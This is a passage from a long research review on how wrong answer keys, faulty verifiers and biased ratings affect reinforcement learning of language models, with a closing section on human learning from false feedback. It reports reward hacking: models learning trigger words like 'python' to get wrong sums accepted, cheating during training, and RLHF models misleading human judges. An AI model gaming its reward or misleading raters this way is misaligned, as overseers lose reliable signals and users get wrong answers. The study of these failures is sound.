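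Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared these two kinds of wrong key. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 800 mathematics problems. In some runs, they replaced correct answers in the key with text the model was unlikely to write. All the model's attempts at those problems got the same mark, so it learned nothing from them. In other runs, they used wrong answers the model had just given, so training reinforced its mistakes. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. Before training, the model averaged 24.8.

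| Share of the key that is wrong | Answers the model is unlikely to give | Wrong answers the model does give |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Training on an answer key that was 90% wrong, with only 80 of 800 problems correct, still raised the model's score by more than 11 points if the wrong answers were ones it never gave, but left it worse than before training if they were its own mistakes. When half the key was wrong, the two kinds of error had almost the same effect on mathematics, but the gap was larger on tests of other subjects (57.2 and 49.1). Yang and colleagues didn't include a run with a fully correct key, so their comparison doesn't show how much the first 10% of errors lowered scores.

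*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that a completely wrong answer key did little harm. Its key consisted of a model's own answers to mathematics problems that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight were right. Some problems had several correct answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form.

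Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, used software and a second model to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with truly wrong answers. After training on these, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC competition problems than after training on correct answers.

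Zhu and Kang found no harmless share of wrong answers. The loss was about 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong, and it grew as the share increased. Models trained on wrong answers also wrote shorter solutions. When allowed several attempts at each problem, they solved fewer problems than the untrained model did.

The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training, so it could match many of them by making its usual mistakes. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one. Such errors harm learning more than errors unrelated to the model's usual mistakes. They do less harm than the errors that Yang and colleagues kept updating to match the model's current answers, which may be why first-attempt accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiment didn't fall below its starting point even when the whole key was wrong.

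Human mistakes were harmful too. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and together they found errors in 372 of the 600 answers. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion weights, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original answers than after training on the corrected ones. The test used separate questions whose answers others had already corrected. This is good evidence that human errors matter, even for large models, but 62% is an extremely high error rate, and such errors in 5% of the answers might do far less harm.

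### The dispute over random rewards

According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues found that training on completely wrong answers raised a model's MATH-500 score by up to 24 points, within five points of the result with correct answers. Other researchers reported that models could learn from random rewards. If these findings are right, a verifier's accuracy would hardly matter.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "random" for very different signals. Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards, which leaves a J of 0.2, so the rewards still favoured right answers. A reward decided by a coin toss has a J of zero. At a J of zero, Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points, and Gupta and Joshi report that Lv, Xie and colleagues found no learning when half the rewards were flipped.

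Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, and the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original. Almost every answer fails against such a key, so training reinforces only the answers that happen to match a random number. This shows that a meaningless key can do serious harm, but it doesn't directly test coin-toss rewards.

A model can also score higher without learning any mathematics. Zhu and Kang rewarded one model for putting its final answer in a box, whether or not the answer was right. It did as well as the model trained on wrong answers, or better by 1.2 to 5.6 points. Much of the apparent benefit of wrong answers could therefore come from learning to format answers so that the checker recognises them. Shao and colleagues have another explanation, that training brings out ways of reasoning the model had already learned in pre-training. Both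 explanations could be true, and neither requires the model to learn from the wrong answers.

Some researchers also credit clipping, which limits how much any one mistaken reward can change the model. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has almost no effect on the average direction of training when updates are small. But Plesner and colleagues show that the simple scaling by J no longer holds with clipping, so clipping may matter more in practice than in the idealised model.

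Because 16.4% of the answers in the "wrong" key were correct, the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones can't be defended for that dataset. This doesn't explain why a model sometimes improves when its rewards contain no information about correctness, and the cause may differ between model families.

### Correcting rewards and repairing labels

If a verifier's error rates are known, a developer can try to correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Their backward correction applies the arithmetic for known label error rates to rewards. It replaces each mark with

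(mark − false-positive rate) / J

If the false positive rate is 20% and the false negative rate is 10%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.14 and a reward of 0 to −0.29. But GRPO then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which produces exactly the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

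Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives every accepted answer a weight of b and every rejected answer a weight of b − 1. If b is 10%, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right answer has a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, so its average weight is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

A wrong answer that passes 20% of the time has an average weight of

0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7

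Training therefore pushes wrong answers down and, on average, leaves right ones alone. The push has size J, so this correction doesn't restore the signal strength lost to errors, but it avoids dividing by J, which would magnify random variation.

To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model re-check a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 450 answers, and the small model re-checks a tenth of the rejected ones and finds five that are right. About 50 rejected answers are then right, so the verifier has rejected about 50 of 500 right answers, a false-negative rate of 10%. The estimate depends on the small model's accuracy and assumes that every accepted answer is right.

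Cai and colleagues report that both corrections brought models almost to the level of training with clean rewards, even when the errors were not fully random. Zhu and Kang could not reproduce this benefit with wrong answer keys. Even when given the true error rate, the forward correction didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO when half of the mathematics answers were wrong. Four other variants of GRPO did no better on the mathematics problems. On the uncorrected database questions, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected answers. The results probably differ because the two studies had different kinds of errors. Wrong answers in a key make J zero or negative on some questions and leave it at 1 on the others, but a correction based on average rates treats every question alike because those rates don't identify which answers are wrong.

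Yang and colleagues tried to find the individual errors instead. Early in training, their model improved at about the same pace on questions with incorrect answer keys as on those with correct ones, because what it learned from the questions with correct keys helped it with the rest. Their method, online label refinement, tracks the model's most common answer to each question. If that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent over several passes, the method replaces the key's answer with it.

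When half of the answer key was wrong, refinement raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 if the wrong answers were ones the model never gave, and from 35.5 to 41.9 if they were the model's own mistakes. More than 90% of the answers it selected were right. The method relies on the model's most common answer being correct, so it can't fix an error in the key when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. When 90% of the key consisted of the model's own mistakes, refinement raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, close to the model's starting score.

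## Reward errors that training learns to exploit

A verifier that accepts a random fifth of all wrong answers does limited harm, because no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than a fifth as often as a right one. Accepting every answer that contains a certain phrase is more dangerous, even if only one answer in a hundred contains it at first, because the model can learn to write the phrase every time.

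### How a rare error becomes common

Exploitation begins when the model happens to write a wrong answer with a feature that causes the verifier to accept it. Training then makes similar answers more likely. Because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, the feature also becomes more common in answers to other problems. The next batch contains more answers with the feature, the verifier rewards more of them, and training reinforces the feature again.

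Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase that makes the verifier accept them, and the verifier makes no other mistakes. Its J (one minus its two error rates) is 0.99, which looks almost perfect. If the phrase became 1.5 times as common with each round of training, 58% of answers would contain it after ten rounds. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. All the answers to a problem then get the same mark, so the model has nothing more to learn from.

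The phrase can spread faster than correct reasoning because it works on every problem, whereas each sum needs its own calculation. On a problem the model cannot solve, an answer with the phrase may be the only one in its group that the verifier accepts. That answer then gets a large advantage, so training on the problem reinforces only the use of the phrase.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such a process takes hold, assuming that the verifier never rejects a right answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows when

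(h − g) · (g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0

Here h, g and n are the directions in which the weights move to make wrongly accepted, right and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so exploitation can reinforce itself. The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also makes wrongly accepted ones more likely. It can also be negative, and may then stop the process.

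The average reward can rise while accuracy falls. If a verifier accepts 40% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, 36% of all answers are right. If it later accepts 60% and half of those are wrong, only 30% are right, though the average reward has risen by half. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the verifier's marks alone, because the marks would be the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting it requires checking a sample of accepted answers by other means.

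### Verifiers with a known fault

Egashira and colleagues tested this by building faults into a perfect verifier for long decimal sums. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step, then measured how many new sums each model got right.

| Verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No faults | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
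| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Either word let the models get full marks without solving anything, but the models learned to use them differently. With "Certainly", Qwen3 put the word at the start and usually went on to solve the sum properly. It stopped improving because the verifier no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With "python", it wrote something that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

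To find out what separates these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse, while phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were slightly worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and brought the final score down to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, faded during training and left the score at 89%.

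A harmful trigger can be too rare to spread. In one test, a model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never triggered the fault. But a model can pick up a trick before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were first trained on examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without such examples, two also cheated, but their performance only levelled off. With so few models, the comparison is only suggestive.

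How often the verifier rewards the word matters too. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't end in complete collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. The likely reason is that solving the sum adds no reward if the word always works, but does if the word works only half the time. A wrong answer with the word then gets half a point on average and a right answer gets one, so ordinary solutions get a higher average reward once the model can solve more than half of the sums.

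A verifier's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. Both versions made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual.

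When a perfect verifier was used for one step in ten, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but with "python" this only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, or about 64,000 correct marks over the whole run, compared with 12,800 at one step in ten. Even then, the models usually kept the trick and added correct reasoning to it.

These were artificial faults in a simple task. The pattern was the same across repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but real verifiers can have several faults at once, and nobody knows in advance what they are.

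### Language models as judges

Language models often grade responses when there is no simple answer to check. According to Gupta and Joshi, these judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, and features unrelated to correctness can affect their verdicts. Larger judges are not reliably safer. In one study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed because the model found worthless answers that its judge accepted.

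Adding judges has limited benefit because they share many of the same faults. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much independent information as two. They also cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a fixed judge can become less accurate as the model it grades improves.

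### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model can have exploitable faults even if every human judgment it was trained on is correct. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to all other responses, while training pushes the language model toward responses that get high scores, including any that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised against them using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model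 selects the one with the highest score.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from the starting model's.

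If α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, best-of-n sampling gives the largest improvement at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 responses. The improvement returns to zero at a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with no more than 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

One possible explanation for the decline is that the reward model is being applied outside the range of its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Training the reward model on more comparisons reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 it did barely better than chance.

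Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their model, the largest possible improvement is

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. If K is not the limit, increasing pM from a thousand to a million raises the maximum only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A thousand times as much feedback therefore supports only about 40% more improvement.

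Their experiments again used a gold model in place of people. The results followed the predicted trend across 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The trend held even when random variation in the choices had changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse. That variation did not favour any recognisable kind of response, so the experiments did not test biases that raters share.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

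### Extreme reward errors

Developers hope that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model will keep training where the reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this protection can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are not rare enough. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

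Suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If training made such errors occur once in a hundred responses, the average score would rise by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15. If training instead made errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses, the average score would also rise by more than 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases, the responses would be no better. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points.

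Best-of-n sampling cannot reach such enormous rewards so easily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, the reward it reaches grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. But the selected responses may still be no better than average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that as n grows, quality keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if their tails are somewhat heavier (Laplace), and falls back to where it started if they are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a good response than from a huge error, but with heavy tails, huge errors are common enough that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

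These results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the response's quality. If the worst responses have the most variable scores, the highest scores can come from bad responses, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the scores ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set eventually lowered the quality of the response picked.

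The reward models researchers have tested look less alarming. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, and found scores consistent with light tails, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible text. Gui and colleagues found few failures among real responses, all of them in programming. But light tails did not prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because reward errors and quality are related, so features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse.

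### When the raters are wrong

In experiments with a gold model, the labels are correct by definition. But people can be mistaken, so in practice a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong thing.

Even a small bias in ratings can give a model an incentive to exploit it. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's reward is 0.4 points higher, the same gain that a real improvement would earn if it won 60% of comparisons. A language model can add words much more easily than it can improve its reasoning. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised models wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. Reward models also tend to overvalue agreement with the user, which is just as easy to produce.

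Gao and colleagues recall the best-known early example, a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, without doing so. People judged the hand by what they saw, and appearing to grasp the ball was easier than grasping it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the same effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. It raised the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming problems, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Experts with hours to check each answer might have caught more of the errors, but most human feedback also comes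 from people in a hurry.

### The dispute over robustness and safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gives human error as one reason. He argues that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings will learn the errors too. He expects the result to be fatal if a sufficiently powerful system then maximised those ratings.

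Zack Davis questioned this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist cites Rolnick and colleagues' finding that networks can learn to recognize digits even with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, and asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance. Commenters replied that networks lose this robustness to noise wherever the wrong label is the most likely one.

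The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is well supported. Some rater errors are random, but raters consistently prefer length, agreement and a convincing manner, and models learn these preferences. The commenters are also right about Rolnick and colleagues' experiment, and the optimist mentions the condition that the true label must stay the most common.

But the condition alone does not show that the damage will be large. If most of the labels for 1% of images are wrong, a classifier will make mistakes on roughly that 1%, because it cannot choose which images people show it. A model in reinforcement learning chooses its own answers, so it can move towards the 1% of cases in which the raters are wrong. The comparison with noisy labels therefore fails, and Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment shows how badly it fails.

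Davis's optimist also argues that language models get most of their abilities from pre-training and that RLHF changes them only a little. The evidence is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation improved the gold score, and stopping in time avoided the decline. But Kwa and colleagues show that a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. The pessimists add that pre-training also teaches a model how people can be fooled, which could make raters' mistakes easier to exploit.

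It is unclear whether more capable models exploit these errors more. One commenter reports hearing from people who work on RLHF that more capable models do. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. But they warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

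The last step, from exploited errors to human extinction, goes far beyond these experiments, which measured wrong sums, worse responses and misled participants. They show that biased feedback can do more harm than slightly reducing performance, but not what a much more capable system would do. Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that perfectly maximises ratings, and it may not apply to models whose training stops well short of that.

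### The pattern of errors matters more than their rate

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifiers and other automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of errors affects training more than their rate does. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger gradually lower accuracy or have only limited effects. Within each type, a higher error rate still does more harm.

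The conclusion fits the controlled experiments, but part of it is true by definition. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Developers may not know whether an error is exploitable until they have trained the model, so the distinction is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion weights, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from a single training run. Some Qwen models had probably already seen the test problems, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The studies differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction and type of each effect, not its size. They found seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable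 errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no training studies of verifiers for long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

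## How people learn from wrong or imprecise feedback

People can check feedback against their own senses and memory. A pupil whose correct answer is marked wrong may redo the sum and decide that the teacher made a mistake. A neural network in ordinary training cannot do this, so people should be harder to mislead.

But people learn from far fewer examples, so random errors have less chance to cancel out. A perception experiment often lasts only a few hundred trials. Under the inverse-square law, learning takes 25 times as many trials when feedback is wrong 40% of the time as when it is perfect, so someone who needs 600 trials with perfect feedback would need 15,000. It is unclear whether people follow this law, and it would be hard to test because few would complete that many trials.

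### Wrong feedback about what people see and hear

In the vernier task, an observer briefly sees two vertical lines, one above the other, and says whether the lower one is shifted left or right. Herzog and Fahle gave 49 observers different kinds of feedback as they practised this task in *The role of feedback in learning a vernier discrimination task* (1997). *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning* (Liu, Dosher and Lu, 2014) lists how much accuracy rose over seven or eight blocks of 80 trials.

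| Feedback | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After every trial | 14.7 |
| After some trials only | 10.5 |
| The percentage correct, after each block | 16.5 |
| A false percentage of about 65%, after each block | 4.3 |
| Random, after every trial | 2.8 |
| None | 2.9 |

Random feedback was about as useless as no feedback, but it didn't make observers worse. Only the three groups with true feedback improved significantly.

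A single percentage score after 80 trials worked about as well as a verdict on every trial, although the score conveys at most 6.3 bits and the verdicts can convey up to 80. Liu and colleagues explain this with a network model that learns partly from its own answers. An observer who is right 70% of the time can learn fairly well from her own answers. The main risk is that she starts answering "left" too often and then learns from that habit. In the model, a good score strengthens a correction that keeps the two answers balanced. The model fits the results well, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings to fit them, so the explanation still needs independent tests.

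The same model predicts that people need outside feedback mainly when a task is hard. In earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, observers who practised at about 85% accuracy learned equally well with and without feedback, while those who practised at about 65% needed it. Observers also learned without feedback when easy trials were mixed with hard ones. But in *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* (Asher, Romei and Hibbard, 2019), observers practised a mix of easy and hard judgments of moving dots over ten days, and only those who received feedback learned robustly. How well people learn without feedback therefore seems to depend on the task.

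Herzog and Fahle also tried fully reversed feedback in 1997, but later descriptions of the result disagree. Asher and colleagues write that all but one observer in that group adapted to it, while Liu and colleagues write that the published data came from a single observer and varied a good deal.

*Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence from a later experiment with 48 students in four groups. Half the trials had large, obvious offsets and always received true feedback. The other half had medium or small offsets, and the program reversed the feedback on either 20% or 80% of them. The students completed seven blocks with feedback, then five without. The table shows accuracy on the medium or small offsets. Its middle column shows the sixth block for the groups with 80% reversed, when their accuracy was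 lowest, and the seventh block for the others.

| Offset | Feedback reversed | First block | Sixth or seventh block | After five blocks without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20% | 89.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Medium | 80% | 77.5% | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Small | 20% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Small | 80% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 49.2% |

Reversing 20% of the verdicts did no measurable harm. Reversing 80% makes the feedback favour wrong answers (a J of −0.6), and accuracy on small offsets fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained by reinforcement learning also shifts toward wrong answers when J is negative. However, the students returned roughly to their starting level without any correct feedback. Each group had only 12 members and each figure is based on ten trials per person, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

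False overall scores also reduced accuracy. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 24 students after every eight trials how many they had got right. Half then received a score that contradicted their estimate, low if they thought they had done well and high if they thought they had done badly. Their accuracy on small offsets fell from 97.9% to 77.1%, then recovered to 91.7% once the scores stopped. The students whose scores agreed with their estimates stayed above 93%. But false scores can sometimes help. Liu and colleagues cite 2009 work by Shibata and colleagues in which exaggerated praise for a whole block improved learning, while scores that were too low had no effect. Encouragement may explain part of the improvement, since an inflated total gives no information about any single trial.

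### Changed answers or changed perception

A student who calls a left offset "right" may see the lines differently, or may only have learned a habit of answering "right". Yang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the wrong feedback did not affect answers to the large offsets. But all their medium and small offsets went to the left, so a student who pressed "right" whenever the offset was hard to see would have produced the same results.

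In *Effects of biased feedback on learning and deciding*, Herzog and Fahle (1999) found that performance recovered as soon as correct feedback returned. They concluded that observers shift their criterion for answering instead of learning to see the lines wrongly. In *Reverse feedback induces position and orientation specific changes*, Herzog, Ewald and colleagues later found that people can develop separate biases for different line orientations and places in the visual field. A bias could therefore also be limited to small offsets, which weakens Yang and colleagues' argument.

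*Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* (Loewenstein, Raviv and Ahissar, 2021) separated the two possibilities more directly. In the experiment, 200 people recruited online judged which of two tones was higher. The tones were identical in a quarter of the trials, so neither answer was right, and feedback was biased only on those trials. When that feedback favoured "the first was higher" 90% of the time, people began to prefer that answer within 40 trials, only about ten of which had identical tones.

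People also tend to hear a tone as closer to the average of earlier tones than it really is. Loewenstein and colleagues designed other feedback to strengthen or weaken this tendency, but it had no measurable effect. A simple network trained to get the most favourable feedback would have changed both its preferred answer and how it combined the tones. In people, feedback apparently changed the decision but not the perception behind it. This would limit the damage from wrong feedback and help explain why people recover quickly, but it would also limit what correct feedback can teach.

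Herzog and Fahle argued in 1999 that their results contradict network models that learn from labels. That may be true of the networks they had in mind, but Liu and colleagues' model, which combines feedback with its own answers, shows a similar fall under biased feedback and a recovery after correct feedback returns.

### Feedback that is right 80% or 50% of the time

With practice, people usually narrow the range of delays between a flash and a tone that they mistake for simultaneity. De Niear, Noel and Wallace (2017), in *The Impact of Feedback on the Different Time Courses*, had 65 young adults judge whether a flash and a tone came at the same time. During 720 training trials, one group received no feedback, and the others received feedback that was right on 100%, 80% or 50% of trials.

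The range narrowed in all four groups, but the improvement lasted longest with fully accurate feedback, where it was statistically significant from about trial 170 until just after the feedback ended. It was significant from trial 305 to 541 with 80% accurate feedback, from trial 219 to 430 with 50% accurate feedback, and from trial 370 to 540 with no feedback. The delay at which the flash and tone seemed most simultaneous moved towards true simultaneity only in the group with fully accurate feedback.

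These results are only weak evidence that each drop in accuracy reduces learning. The group with accurate feedback had 25 members and the groups with errors had 13 and 12, so the same improvement would reach significance more easily in the larger group. When De Niear and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found no significant differences in how much the range narrowed over time. Feedback that is right half the time contains no information in this task, so the improvement in that group probably came from practice alone, as it did in the group without feedback.

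### When learners trust the feedback over their senses

In movement tasks, people may follow wrong feedback even when they can see for themselves what happened. Buekers, Magill and Hall tested this in 1992 with a row of lights that came on one after another. Learners had to respond when the last light came on, and could see whether they were early or late. The experimenters gave some learners results that were wrong by 100 milliseconds. Those learners adjusted their timing to fit the false results and kept the error on later tests that gave them no results. Learners who had first practised with true results also began to follow the false ones when the experimenters switched to them.

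Unlike the vernier observers, these learners did not return to their earlier accuracy when the feedback stopped. One possible reason is that a constant error of a tenth of a second is too small to contradict what the learner sees, whereas being told "incorrect" on an easy judgment is clearly suspicious. The false results were also consistent (a systematic error, in the terms used for models), so learners could easily learn to get perfect results by responding a little earlier or later every time.

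### Training on clearer cases than real life offers

Feedback can be noisy even when outcomes are recorded perfectly. Two patients with the same scan may have different outcomes, and the weaker of two teams sometimes wins. The learner has to work out which outcome is more likely from conflicting examples.

Giguère and Love argued in 2013 that people do this badly because of how memory works. In their account, a person facing a new case recalls a few similar ones and goes with what happened in most of them. Suppose 70% of cases of a certain kind are tumours. The best strategy is always to answer "tumour", which is right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls a single case at random answers "tumour" only 70% of the time, and is right in

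0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Recalling three cases and taking the majority raises this to about 61%. More training doesn't help, because it adds memories without increasing the number that the person recalls at once. But if the teacher relabels every training case of this kind "tumour", all the memories agree and the person reaches 70%.

Giguère and Love found that people performed better on real, noisy cases after training on an idealised version. Machine-learning systems that drew on all their training examples did not need this. When Giguère and Love made these systems sample only a few memories, as people do, the systems' results resembled people's. The most important difference between people and networks in learning from noisy labels is probably that a large network can combine thousands of examples into one rule, while a person may remember them all but use only a few for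 each decision.

Idealised training can make learners overconfident and leave them unprepared for unusual cases. Someone who has seen only cleaned-up outcomes can't know, for example, that 30% of similar cases go the other way, so she may choose the likelier answer but be far too confident about it. In 2014 Hornsby and Love trained people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group practised only on images that earlier participants had found fairly unambiguous, while another saw the full range. The first group was more accurate on a varied test, but had difficulty with images very unlike those it had trained on. Because Hornsby and Love selected clear images rather than relabelling unclear ones, their result supports choosing clear examples more directly than correcting labels.

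Mi and Summerfield (2026), in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, found no benefit from removing randomness from the feedback in a different task. People saw three shapes from a set of six and predicted sun or rain. Each shape had a hidden weight towards sun or rain, and the sum of the three weights determined the probability of each outcome. One group of 42 learned from outcomes drawn at random with those probabilities, so rain sometimes followed evidence for sun. Another group of 52 always saw the more likely outcome. The two groups did equally well on a later test without feedback. For someone who would otherwise score 75%, the results are compatible with an effect of about five percentage points in either direction, so a modest benefit remains possible.

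Mi and Summerfield had predicted this result. When three shapes appear together, the learner has to work out which of them to credit for the outcome. People often credit each shape as if it alone had caused the outcome. If a square and a circle suggest sun while a diamond strongly suggests rain, a sunny outcome makes them doubt the diamond too much. People can still make this mistake when random outcomes are removed. The group that received cleaned-up outcomes did better on combinations it had already seen than on new ones, which suggests that some people memorised answers instead of learning the weights.

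Other changes to the training did help. People who practised with one shape at a time did better on three-shape tests than people who practised with three, even though three-shape practice was more like the test. The same advantage appeared in several repetitions of the experiment and in a second task with symbols for arithmetic operations. People also did better after practising mainly on combinations with strong evidence for sun or rain, and worse after practising mainly on combinations with weak evidence.

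The benefit from strong evidence fits the mammogram results, because people learned more from clear cases in both experiments. This makes the conflict with Giguère and Love narrower than it first appears. Cleaner outcomes may help when the main difficulty is recalling conflicting examples, but may do little when it is deciding which part of an example caused the outcome. No experiment has yet tested these two explanations against each other in one task.

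### How exact feedback should be

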